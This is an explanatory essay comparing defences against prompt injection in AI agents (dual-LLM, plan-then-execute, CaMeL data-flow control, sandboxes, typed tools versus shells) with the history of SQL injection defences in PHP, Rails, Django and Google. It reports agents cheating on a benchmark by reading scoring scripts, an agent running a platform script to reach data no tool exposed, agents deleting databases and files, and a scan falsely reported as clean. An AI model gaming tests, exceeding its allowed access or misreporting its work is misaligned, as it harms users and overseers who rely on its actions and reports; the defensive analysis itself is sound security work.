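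Another option is to show the user each message before sending it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant much like this one in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think reviewing messages is a small burden on a desktop screen but a larger one by voice. A careful user would notice Northfield's price in this example, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss a less obvious leak.

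### Deciding before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't try to make the model immune. They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build an agent on this principle, each of which gives up some flexibility:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
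|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of calls and never sees their results | The choice of call, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any outside data | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
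| Dual LLM | One model has tools but sees outside text only as a label such as `$VAR$`; another reads the text but has no tools | The text behind the label |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then calls tools and models without tools | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The first call, which the model made from the request |

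The action selector is the closest to a parameterized query, and the paper's own example is a prepared SQL query whose placeholders the agent fills in. Plan-then-execute would stop Harrow's hidden text from adding a call or changing the recipient, but the text could still affect what the assistant searches for and what it writes in the body.

The paper applies these patterns to an assistant that organises files, for example by finding all tax-related PDFs and moving them to a folder. With access to a shell, the assistant can do this and almost anything else, but any file it reads could contain instructions for it. Even if it can use only `find` and `mv`, hostile text could lead it to copy private files to a shared drive. A fixed set of operations is secure against instructions in the files, but it leaves most of the work to the developer, who has to anticipate what users will want.

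Map-reduce is a better fit. The main model sends each file to a separate model that can only answer yes or no to whether the file is about tax, and the main model receives only these answers. Instructions in a hostile file can send that file to the wrong folder, but they can't affect what happens to other files. The restriction on output matters as much as the restriction on tools, because if the separate model could return a paragraph, that paragraph could carry the hostile instructions to the main model.

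### An agent that writes SQL

Another example in the paper is an agent that uses a company's databases to answer questions such as which of two products is likely to sell better. The agent selects the tables it needs, writes an SQL query and runs it. It can then write Python code to analyse the results and draw a chart, and it repeats these steps until it considers the answer good enough.

Parameterized queries can't secure this agent, because the model writes the whole query, just as a coding agent writes a whole shell command. An attacker might control the question or some of the stored data, such as a customer review that contains instructions. If the agent reads that review in its query results, the instructions could influence its next query or its Python code.

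Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' first remedy is to stop the model from reading the query results. The model writes the query and the analysis code beforehand, and ordinary software runs both. If the review appears in the results, the code treats it as text to count or display, so the instructions in it never reach a model and have no effect.

This protection makes the agent less useful. The model can't detect that a query returned nothing because a product has a different name in the database, and it can't check whether the results answer the question. The agent can still write a single query and present the results, which is enough for simple questions. A malicious user can still attack the agent through the question.

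The paper's second measure is to run the Python code in a sandbox, which, according to the paper, doesn't reduce usefulness. A sandbox is less necessary for SQL than for Python, because SQL can do fewer things and the database has its own access rights. An agent that only answers questions can use a read-only login limited to certain tables. Then even a badly misled model couldn't delete a table, though it could still reveal anything the login can read, as the furniture maker's assistant did.

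Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are less enthusiastic about asking the user to approve each step, because every question and query adds more approvals. Automated filters would avoid these interruptions, but attackers can fool them, and the filters sometimes block harmless requests.

### Following the data

CaMeL addresses the problem that the plan can be safe while the values are not. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it as an implementation of code-then-execute. It adds data-flow control, which means that software keeps track of where each value came from and where it may go. For the furniture maker's request, it would work roughly like this:

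1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens Harrow's e-mail, works out the question, searches the inbox and sends a reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires understanding free text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model never sees the text.
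4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and who may read it. When the program combines values, it combines their records as well.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a security policy. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose that the program computes a reply *z* from two messages, *x* and *y*. The reply has the sources of both, but only people who may read both messages may read it:

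```
sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Suppose an agent's reply to Harrow draws on both an earlier message to Harrow with the delivery date and Northfield's offer. The user and Harrow may read the earlier message, and the user and Northfield may read the offer, so only the user may read a reply that combines them. If the policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the body, the interpreter stops the reply to Harrow.

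The interpreter would stop the message even if the quarantined model had rephrased Northfield's price, because the record depends on what the model received rather than on the words it wrote. So the interpreter can work without detecting the hidden instruction or analysing the reply's meaning. This works more like a parameterized query than any filter for suspicious text does.

But the same rule can block harmless replies. If the search returns both messages and the quarantined model reads them together, the interpreter restricts the reply even if it mentions only the delivery date. It also restricts the reply if the date comes from an internal message that Harrow has never seen. The user then has to approve the reply, and a user who gets many such requests may stop reading them carefully. Someone also has to write the policies and decide who may read what, neither of which a parameterized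 query requires.

Data-flow control also doesn't guarantee a message is accurate. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another action, but it can alter the schedule the boss receives.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents handle e-mail, banking, travel bookings and workplace messages. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A loss of seven percentage points seems modest for a defence that doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

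The loss could be much larger for programming. In office tasks like these, an agent can often plan its steps from the request alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the same of their e-mail assistant, whose sequence of actions should rarely depend on what the messages contain. But a programmer fixing a bug runs the tests, reads the error message and then decides which file to open next. An agent that must settle its plan before reading any output can't work this way. Letting it read the output first could expose it to text from outsiders, which both error messages and source files can contain.

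## Why do AI labs keep giving agents a shell?

A shell lets agents complete more tasks than the typed tools developers have written so far, and in some tests it also costs less. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks from a simulated software company. Agents with only a shell scored 67% to 69%, while agents with only typed tools scored about 45%. Other research suggests that such gaps come mostly from operations the tools lack, and much less from the structured format.

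### What a shell offers

Suppose an agent has to rename a function throughout a large project. With a shell, it can do this in one line:

```
grep -rl old_name src | xargs sed -i 's/old_name/new_name/g'
```

`grep` lists the files in `src` that contain the old name. The vertical bar passes the list to `xargs`, which runs `sed` to replace the name in each file. Nobody had to write a renaming tool. With typed tools for searching and editing, the agent might need one call to find the files and another for each file it changes. The line also has a typical shell flaw. `xargs` splits its input at spaces, so it treats a file called `old build.py` as two files.

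Agents often combine programs like this. In the software company tasks, Mak and colleagues found that the median shell call contained four commands, and 94% of calls used pipes, multiple lines or some other way of combining steps. In a second set of tasks, analysing business documents, the agents mostly used the shell to run short programs they had written.

Models also know many shell programs from their training. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between a shell and MCP as a matter of where this knowledge is held. A model with a shell can propose a change to a GitHub project by writing `gh pr create`, which uses GitHub's command-line program. The harness only has to mention that `gh` is installed. With MCP, the harness has to send a description of a `create_pull_request` tool and its arguments.

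The same paper cites the developer Peter Steinberger's argument that every model's training data includes decades of manuals, tutorials and questions about the Unix shell, but far fewer tool schemas. An agent can also learn about an unfamiliar program by running it with `--help`.

### What typed tools cost

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness normally sends every tool definition with each one. When Alier Forment and colleagues connected GitHub's official MCP server to Claude Code, each request contained 74 definitions: 44 for GitHub's tools, 27 for Claude Code's own tools and three for reading other MCP material. AI companies charge less for repeated text, but the definitions still take up space in the model's context, the text it can consider at once.

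A harness can avoid much of this by fetching definitions only when the model looks them up. The Hermes harness, for example, gives the model one tool that describes GitHub's tools and another that calls them by name. Its successful runs with MCP used a median of 70,836 input tokens, compared with 216,986 for four harnesses that sent all 44 definitions every time. Hermes also differs from those four in many other ways, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

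MCP's effect on token use is hard to sum up in one figure. One widely quoted estimate puts it at 35 times as many tokens as command-line tools. Alier Forment and colleagues tested this with seven harnesses and five models on a single task, which included changing a file on GitHub and proposing the change for review. In 13 pairs of successful runs with the same harness and model, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The choice of harness had a more consistent effect. Even without MCP, Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as a minimal harness called pi, though that figure includes only two of its runs.

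Intermediate results also take up context. If an agent copies a document between two services with ordinary tool calls, the first call returns the whole document to the model, and the model has to write it out again as an argument to the second. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) calls this a subtler problem than the tool definitions. He had already stopped using MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and code libraries more effective.

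He was commenting on Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which proposes that the agent write a program to call the tools. The program can pass the document along without showing it to the model, and the agent can look up only the definitions it needs. In Anthropic's example, transferring data from Google Drive to the sales software Salesforce, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, though one example doesn't establish the typical saving. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had published similar findings under the name "Code Mode".

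A set of tools can also lack the operation a task requires. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, asked agents to order an iPad through ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue, but none of its 83 tools could place an order, so the agent opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. An agent with a terminal made quoting errors in its first requests and tried some addresses that didn't exist. It then saved the request to a temporary file, which avoided the quoting problem, and placed the order.

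### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

Some of the best-known evidence on agents' interfaces dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. SWE-agent, a coding agent from that year, performed better with purpose-built commands for viewing and editing files than with a bare shell. Another 2024 project, CodeAct, had models act by writing code instead of JSON tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) summarises CodeAct's results as up to 20% higher task success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that required several tools.

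In 2025, a team that included two of SWE-agent's developers released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only bash. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) may explain why the special commands became less important. The researchers tested three models on 65 programming problems with six interfaces, running each combination ten times, for 11,700 runs. One interface was bash alone, and another added typed tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files.

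The typed tools barely changed the overall success rate but made success more consistent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest model, the estimated chance of solving a problem nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose only from 25.2% to 28.3%. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to fewer malformed commands and broken edits, which the weakest model made most often.

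The stronger models used more tokens with the typed tools because they made several calls to do what they would otherwise have done in one bash command. All the models kept their shell in this comparison, so it shows the benefit of adding typed tools, not what is lost by relying on them alone.

### Taking the shell away

Mak and colleagues tested agents without a shell, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, such as comparing CVs with hiring requirements that coworkers have posted in a chat. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The researchers wrote 60 typed tools for the first benchmark and used the 20 that came with the second.

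They also tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short Python program that can act only by calling the typed tools. This resembles Anthropic's proposal.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
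| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash and tools the agent writes itself | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

Bash alone also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than typed tools alone. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 cost an average of $0.37 per task with bash alone and $1.20 with typed tools alone. Adding typed tools to bash made no detectable difference to the scores.

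The gap on TheAgentCompany between agents with and without a shell depends partly on the 60 tools the researchers wrote, which covered the services involved in the tasks but not everything a shell could reach. Agents without a shell failed mostly because they left work incomplete or couldn't get access to something, so a better set of tools might have narrowed the gap.

The shell also made cheating easier. During development, some agents with a shell extracted answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the final runs.

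### A typed tool that can do almost anything

Bechard and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, found an even larger gap. They tested agents on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, the software development platform GitLab and the business program ERPNext. Across four models, agents with existing MCP servers completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, while agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79%. No tool existed for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Even on tasks that had the necessary tools, the MCP agents completed only 52% to 60%, partly because the tools could set only some of a record's fields.

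To find out whether this was due to the missing shell or the narrow tools, the researchers built another agent with a single typed tool:

```
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

This tool sends any request to the platform and adds the login details itself. The agent had no shell and no files.

| Interface | Success, Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Success, Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
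| Existing MCP tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| `api_call` | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The agent with `api_call` did as well as the agent with a terminal, at less than a third of the cost. Because no shell parses its arguments, this tool would prevent the kind of error that erased the Mythic Society's files. But it allows any request that the login permits, so it would not prevent a decision like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. In this test, agents did almost as well with a structured format as with a terminal, but much worse when developers restricted them to a narrow set of operations.

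Most of the tasks took only a few requests, which suited `api_call`. An agent updating hundreds of records would need a separate `api_call` for each one, while a shell script could loop over them. A shell can also save a large response to disk and show the model only the relevant lines.

Narrow tools didn't always keep the agents to the intended operations either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent with MCP tools created a script on the platform and ran it there to reach data that no tool exposed. Even if all its arguments have types, a tool that can store and run code is an escape hatch, much like Django's `raw`.

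*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared the formats more strictly by offering the same operations, run by the same software, either as MCP tools or as text commands with options. The commands scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of six models and three simulated environments, and the MCP tools scored higher in the other eight. Qwen3-14B scored 57% with commands and 20% with MCP on household tasks, but did better with MCP on online shopping.

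These results suggest that command-line syntax has no general advantage. But they don't refute Steinberger's argument about training, because the experiment used its own commands. Models may still do better with real programs they know well, such as `git`.

### Code that calls typed tools

Programs that call typed tools might combine the strengths of both approaches, because they can loop and pass data between steps while the tools' handlers still determine what actions are possible. Patel and colleagues, at PwC, compared such programs with JSON calls using 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard test of function calling. Eleven models were at least as accurate with programs as with JSON calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72.2% with JSON calls to 82.8% with programs.

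Three older models did much worse with programs. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 55.0% because it wrote the characters `\n` where its script needed a line break. The newer models mostly avoided this mistake, so programs may have become more practical because models improved.

This test only checked whether the model made the right calls. No real service responded, so the programs never had to handle unexpected results. On TheAgentCompany, where programs did have to handle them, Mak and colleagues found that only 65% of program runs reported success, compared with 93% of individual tool calls. This may help explain why programs improved the score in only one of the researchers' four comparisons with ordinary tool calls.

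Programs preserve the tools' limits only if they can't bypass the tools. Mak and colleagues ran the programs in an environment without a shell. Patel and colleagues ran them as ordinary Python scripts, which could have called the operating system directly. That didn't matter for their test of accuracy, but an attacker could exploit it in a real product.

### Developers who prefer typed tools

Some developers have moved away from giving agents a shell. Grumpy Sage's *Why I Stopped Letting Claude Shell Out for Security Scans* describes a company founder who asked Claude Code to scan a project for exposed passwords and SQL injection. Claude had earlier changed to a subdirectory and never changed back, so it scanned only six files and reported that the project was clean. Twelve hours later, an error message revealed a service key in a file that Claude had supposedly checked.

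The author's company, Cybrium, now offers its scanners to agents through an MCP server with ten tools. The scanning tool requires an absolute path, so the result doesn't depend on the current directory. It also returns the number of files it scanned, so a count of 6 for a project with thousands of files should alert the agent or its user that something went wrong.

This is weak evidence that typed tools work better overall. It is one second-hand story, without measurements, from someone who promotes a competing product. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a shell keeps its current directory and other settings from one command to the next, and an agent can lose track of them. A command-line scanner could fix much of the problem too, by requiring an absolute path and reporting how many files it scanned.

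In *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, Poehnelt recommends combining the two approaches. Poehnelt built a command-line program for Google's office applications that accepts structured JSON and checks it for mistakes agents tend to make. For example, the program rejects file paths that lead outside the current directory and document IDs that contain a question mark. A dry-run option lets an agent check a request without sending it.

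If the agent uses this program through a shell, it still has to put the JSON in quotation marks:

```
gws sheets spreadsheets create --json '{"properties": {"title": "Q1 Budget"}}'
```

An apostrophe in the title would break the command, as in the earlier `Bob's files` example. Bechard and colleagues' agents ran into similar trouble. In notes they kept for later tasks, the agents repeatedly warned against putting JSON directly in a shell command and recommended a temporary file. Poehnelt's program can also run as an MCP server, which avoids the shell and its quoting rules. The article doesn't measure whether agents perform better that way.

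### Confining the shell

As Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation shows, AI labs have generally kept the shell and advised developers to confine it.

A sandbox can limit a command without working out what it means, because the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or connect to another computer. The same limits apply to `rm`, to a script the agent has written and to any program the script starts. Checks on the command's text, such as Anthropic's list of nine allowed commands, can't enforce limits this way.

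Developers often let the agent write files only inside the project directory. In such a sandbox, the command that deleted Matt Shumer's home directory could have deleted only project files. To limit network access, a developer can send all traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on requests only to approved addresses.

Bechard and colleagues suggest combining these limits with restricted access to login details. The agent would run in a container that can reach only its own working files and the business platform. The proxy would hold the password or access token and add it to each request, so the agent could use the platform without seeing it. A proxy that didn't approve Railway's address would have blocked the request that deleted PocketOS's database, even though the agent had found a token.

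The researchers think it is better to limit what the agent's login can do than which commands the agent can run. In their ServiceNow test with Sonnet 4.6, 97% of the agent's tool calls ran `curl`. Permitting `curl` gives the agent access to the whole platform, but if it is forbidden, the agent writes a short script that does the same thing. A read-only login prevents the agent from changing records with either `curl` or a script. The researchers did not test this design against attacks, and in their experiments the agent could read its login details.

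In a comparison by Alier Forment and colleagues, agents often ignored the interface they were assigned. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed GitHub's credentials from the shell in the MCP runs, so any attempt to use `gh` instead of the MCP tools failed. A structured tool interface therefore doesn't limit an agent much if the agent also has a shell with the same access.

### A database account with few permissions

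A restricted database account limits damage in a similar way. For an application that only reports on products and reviews, an administrator can write this:

```
GRANT SELECT ON products, reviews TO report_app;
```

If the account has no other permissions, the database rejects everything else, whoever wrote the query. A sandbox has the same strength.

But database permissions can be more precise, because they distinguish reading from deleting and one table from another. A basic sandbox controls access to files and network addresses, and it has no information about which folder in a project is a disposable cache and which contains the only copy of someone's photographs. If the furniture maker's assistant may send e-mail to Harrow, a network limit won't stop it from including Northfield's price in the message.

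An agent with a shell writes its own commands, so the sandbox is often its main defence, whereas a web application's restricted database account backs up queries that developers wrote in advance. The sandbox also blocks some legitimate work, such as downloading a library or changing a file in another project, which gives users a reason to switch it off. Most of the users affected by GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions had switched it off.

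### Why the economics differ

Parameterized queries let developers keep nearly all of SQL and suited how they already worked. An online shop's developers know that the site has to find products and record orders, so they write those queries before the first customer arrives. Keeping the text of each query fixed rules out only things the site was never supposed to do.

A general-purpose agent has to handle requests that its developers never listed. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools for 174 tasks, and agents with only those tools still scored about a third lower than agents with bash. The loss was smaller on APEX-Agents, at 5 to 7 percentage points. Developers also have to update tools when the services behind them change.

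Benchmarks measure the drawbacks of removing the shell better than the benefits. Bechard and colleagues' automatic checks test whether the agent made the requested change, but not whether it left everything else alone. A separate audit of the agents' requests found that unintended changes were rare. A lab that removed the shell would therefore see lower scores immediately, while its users would gain protection against accidents that seldom occur in such tests.

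The trade-off is different for an agent with a limited job, because its developer can list most of the operations it needs. The ERPNext server in Bechard and colleagues' test has only seven tools, but they can create, read and update almost any type of record. Agents that used it scored 7 to 12 percentage points lower than agents with a terminal, a far smaller gap than on ServiceNow. Even a broad set of tools can leave out a dangerous one. This server has no tool for deleting records, so agents using it could not complete ten of the 207 tasks.

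## How much did safe defaults matter, and who sets the defaults for agents?

An agent connected to the ERPNext server cannot delete a record, whatever it has read or decided, because the server's developers did not include a delete tool. Few protections against SQL injection have been this firm. Most depended on a programmer remembering to call a function or an administrator leaving a setting alone. Web developers' experience suggests that protection works much better when nobody has to remember it, although the most controlled study of the question has little evidence on SQL injection itself.

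### Four levels of protection

Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, sort the protections in web frameworks into four levels:

| Level | What the developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing, and can't remove it without giving up the framework | Spring Web Flow's defence against forged requests |
| Opt-out | Nothing, but can switch it off or go around it | An ORM that also lets developers send SQL directly |
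| Opt-in | Switch it on once for the whole application | A password encoder in Acegi Security |
| Manual | Call a function every time | A filter for text that a page is about to display |

They call every level except manual "automatic". Escaping is manual, and so are parameterized queries if the library also accepts finished query strings, because the developer has to choose to use a placeholder each time.

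### Nine versions of one website

The study used the results of a 2007 programming contest in which nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same small community site. Three teams used Perl, three PHP and three Java, and each chose its own frameworks. Nobody mentioned security to the teams. Finifter later read all the code and confirmed each flaw he found with a working attack. The researchers also ran an automatic scanner on the sites.

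The researchers found 91 flaws, with at least four in every version. For each flaw, they looked for a framework feature that would have prevented it. A framework the team was already using offered manual protection in 37 cases and automatic protection in only two.

The gap between 37 and 2 exaggerates the difference between manual and automatic protection, because few of the frameworks had automatic protection that a team could have neglected. The count also leaves out every case in which a protection worked. The more telling evidence is that in 30 of the 91 cases, the team had used the manual protection correctly elsewhere, so the developers knew how to call the function but missed a place.

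Only four of the flaws were SQL injection, and they appeared in two of the nine versions. Finifter and Wagner found no significant relationship between the level of protection and the number of SQL injection flaws. They were very unlikely to find one for automatic protection because, with one exception, the frameworks offered only manual protection or none against SQL injection, cross-site scripting and unauthorised access.

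The evidence for automatic protection comes from other flaws. Seven teams had frameworks with automatic protection for sessions, the records of who is logged in, and all seven sites managed them securely. The two teams without such a framework both got it wrong. If the protection made no difference, the chance that the two insecure sites would be exactly those two is:

```
1 / (9 choose 2) = 1/36 ≈ 0.028
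```

That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers tested 19 hypotheses, so they expected about one to meet it by chance. They describe even their strongest results as suggestive.

Opt-in protection helps only if developers know about it and switch it on, and its results were mixed. Three of the seven teams with secure sessions used opt-in protection. But the paper lists four teams whose frameworks offered secure password storage as an option, and all four stored passwords insecurely. Two of those four used PHP, and the paper contradicts itself about whether the option existed for them.

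The researchers also knew of no framework that automatically prevented users from bypassing access rules. Someone has to specify who may see what, and the invoice query was missing a condition on the owner.

### PHP's automatic quoting

In February 2000, a PHP user proposed on the project's bug tracker that PHP's database functions accept a question mark as a placeholder. A PHP developer suggested calling `addslashes`, an escaping function, on each value instead. Programmers had to make that call themselves, but PHP already had an automatic alternative called magic quotes, which escaped all incoming data before the program received it.

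Magic quotes required nothing from the developer, but they used escaping at a point where PHP couldn't know how the program would use the data. *Improvements for PHP application portability in PHP.next* (2011) gives two queries to illustrate this:

```
"SELECT * FROM t WHERE name = '$name'"
"SELECT * FROM t WHERE id = $id"
```

Magic quotes usually protected the first query but not the second, which has the same weakness as the phone number field in Forristal's 1998 article. They also didn't account for the character set or the particular database's escaping rules.

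Some servers had PHP's magic quotes feature on and others had it off. A program that had to run on both needed to check the setting, remove any escaping that PHP had added, and then escape the data properly. If it escaped the data twice, the name O'Brien could be stored with a backslash in it. By 2005, the *Magic Quotes* chapter of PHP's own manual recommended turning the feature off and escaping data where necessary.

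Withdrawing magic quotes took much longer. In a *Request for Comments*, PHP's name for a formal proposal, Olson (2008) planned to discourage them in version 5.3 and remove them in version 6. He worried most about the sudden change for users who had the feature on by default. In another *Request for Comments*, Convissor (2011) pointed out that the feature was still on by default in PHP itself, although the configuration files that came with PHP turned it off. PHP warned only users who had explicitly turned the feature on, so anyone relying on the built-in default saw no warning.

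Convissor thought that people who relied on magic quotes for security were misguided, but that some did so without knowing it. Their applications would become vulnerable if PHP quietly turned the feature off, so he proposed removing it over several major versions with increasingly strict warnings. PHP's developers instead removed it in the next release, 5.4.

A bad default can be hard to withdraw because it works some of the time. The same could happen with an agent harness that filters shell commands. Users who have seen the filter block a dangerous command may give the agent more access than the filter can make safe.

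### Removing the old MySQL functions

PHP's original functions for MySQL accepted only a finished query string, while two newer libraries, MySQLi and PDO, supported prepared statements. In 2012 PHP's developers voted 25 to 12 to show a warning whenever a program connected through the old functions, according to PHP's *Request for Comments*.

The objections were mostly about existing code. WordPress and Plesk, a program that hosting companies use to manage servers, still depended on the old functions, and thousands of tutorials taught them. One developer argued that the functions were not broken, since careful programmers had used them safely for years. Another, Anthony Ferrara, explained that removing magic quotes had been easier because no current open-source tool relied on them by the time PHP began to warn about them. He wanted to persuade projects such as WordPress to switch first, and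 have PHP add the warnings a year or two later.

PHP 7.0 dropped the old functions fifteen years after the request for placeholders, following a January 2015 vote recorded in *PHP RFC* (Popov, 2014). Anyone who still needed the functions could install them separately.

The change made placeholders available to every PHP programmer but didn't make anyone use them. MySQLi and PDO also run queries already assembled as strings, so the protection was still manual on Finifter and Wagner's scale. Programmers had to choose a placeholder each time, just as they previously had to call `addslashes`. That may help explain why so much of the PHP code that Dennis and colleagues collected from GitHub joined text into queries, though many of those files may be old.

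### Rails and Django

Ruby on Rails, a web framework for Ruby, set a safe default for its users by making its ORM, Active Record, the usual way to reach the database. The Rails guide presents Active Record as a more readable and expressive alternative to raw SQL that works the same way with most databases. A beginner who follows the guide to save effort also gets bound values, perhaps without having heard of injection. Django's ORM has the same role in Python.

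Both are opt-out, and the ways out caused trouble. Several Active Record methods took text that looked like a column name but could contain any SQL. One is `pluck`, which fetches chosen columns. *Rails 6.1 SQL Injection Updates* (2021) describes how Rails closed this gap in two steps. Version 6.0 printed a warning when `pluck` received anything but a column name, and version 6.1 refused it. A developer who really wants SQL there has to mark it:

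```
User.pluck(column)             # from 6.1, accepts only a column name
User.pluck(Arel.sql(column))   # accepts any SQL
```

`Arel.sql` doesn't make the text passed to it safe. The Ruby on Rails documentation warns against passing it values from users, though `Arel.sql` now accepts placeholders for them. Its main advantage is that a reviewer can find the risky queries by searching for its name. The cleanup was also incomplete, because `reselect`, which replaces the list of columns in a query, still took any SQL string in Rails 6.1.

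Some developers disliked the change. In the forum discussion *Default AR order behaviour*, a member of a small team complained that Rails had no setting to turn the check off. The team already thought carefully about its SQL, and the first thing it did was override the methods. Any developer can override an opt-out default, and those most confident in their own care may be the most likely to do so.

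Django has several ways to write raw SQL. Kaplan-Moss, one of Django's original developers, ranks them and recommends avoiding one, `extra()`. The ones he recommends all accept parameters separately. Even so, Walls reports in *Extend admonition to avoid constructing query expressions from unsanitized user input* that Django's security team occasionally receives demonstrations that pass user input into arguments meant only for text written by developers. Because the arguments were never meant for user input, the team doesn't treat these as vulnerabilities in Django, and Walls extended the warning in the documentation instead.

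### WordPress and its plugins

WordPress gave plugin authors a function called `prepare`, which takes a query with placeholders and a list of values. But the functions that run a query also accept any finished string, so protection is manual and depends on thousands of independent developers remembering to use `prepare` for every query that includes outside data.

WordPress also preserved the behavior of magic quotes. It escaped incoming data itself if PHP hadn't, so that plugins would receive the same data on every server. A mailing-list thread, *add_magic_quotes() Plans for removal?*, quotes a 2010 message in which John Blackbourn wrote that the developers would have liked to remove this behavior, but too many plugins expected escaped data. He wondered whether WordPress might be stuck with it forever.

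WordPress plugins now account for a large number of SQL injection reports, while ordinary use of Active Record rarely causes comparable flaws in Rails applications. Defaults don't explain the whole difference. Many plugin authors are amateurs, WordPress sites are more numerous, and security companies get publicity by searching plugins for flaws. But the history does show that a platform has difficulty changing a default once other people's code depends on it. Rails could refuse raw text in `pluck` because each application's developers would see the error and fix it, whereas a WordPress site's owner usually can't repair a plugin that a WordPress update breaks.

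### Google's rule for query text

Google went further than frameworks that leave the safe path optional. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google's database libraries reject unsafe queries before the program can run. Kern, a security engineer at Google, has worked on this approach for more than a decade.

A query function relies on an unstated condition, that somebody constructed the query text safely. The function can't check this by examining the text, because a string carries no record of where its parts came from. Google therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a compiler can check. All the query text must come from strings that the developer wrote in the source code, so values from outside have to go through placeholders.

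A special type called `TrustedSqlString` enforces the rule. Only a few functions can create a value of this type, and they accept only literal text. The database library then accepts only this type:

```
q.AppendLiteral("SELECT y FROM t WHERE x = ?")   // compiles
q.AppendLiteral(input)                           // does not compile
```

In Go, a library can restrict query text to trusted strings with very little code. `AppendLiteral` expects a type that is private to the library. Go converts literal text to this type automatically, but an ordinary string variable has a different type, and code outside the library can't convert it because it can't name the private type. A query made by joining trusted strings is also trusted, however many pieces it has.

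The rule also covers table and column names, which placeholders can't protect. A developer who wants visitors to choose the sort order has to write each option as a literal:

```
if sort == "price" {
    q.AppendLiteral(" ORDER BY price")
} else {
    q.AppendLiteral(" ORDER BY name")
}
```

This is an allow-list, and the compiler leaves the developer little choice but to write one. FacturaScripts' faulty sorting code would not have compiled.

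### Exceptions that someone else approves

Some programs need arbitrary SQL, such as an analytics tool that runs queries its users write. Google explains in a handbook on secure systems that its developers can use a separate package called `unsafequery` if a security engineer approves. Few queries need it. One engineer, working on this part-time in rotation, reviews new exceptions for hundreds to thousands of developers. If several teams ask for the same exception, the library's authors consider adding a safe function for it.

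On Finifter and Wagner's scale, Google's rule and Rails's `Arel.sql` are both opt-out. The scale doesn't distinguish between a developer who can opt out alone and one who needs a colleague's consent. That difference could matter a great deal, since the Rails team that overrode the check needed nobody's permission.

Google couldn't convert all its code at once. It added a second version of each query function that accepted only the new type, and restricted the old version to existing callers, so new code had to use the safe version. As developers rewrote old code for other reasons, the number of unsafe calls fell, and eventually someone could convert the rest by hand. This was easier because most of Google's code is in one repository, where the same team can change a function and everything that calls it.

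The company also found that developers readily accepted the rule, even those whose code had already been safe, as long as the error appeared immediately and was easy to fix. Developers see a compiler error while they are still working on the line, but they get a reviewer's comment after they have finished, when changing the design is more annoying.

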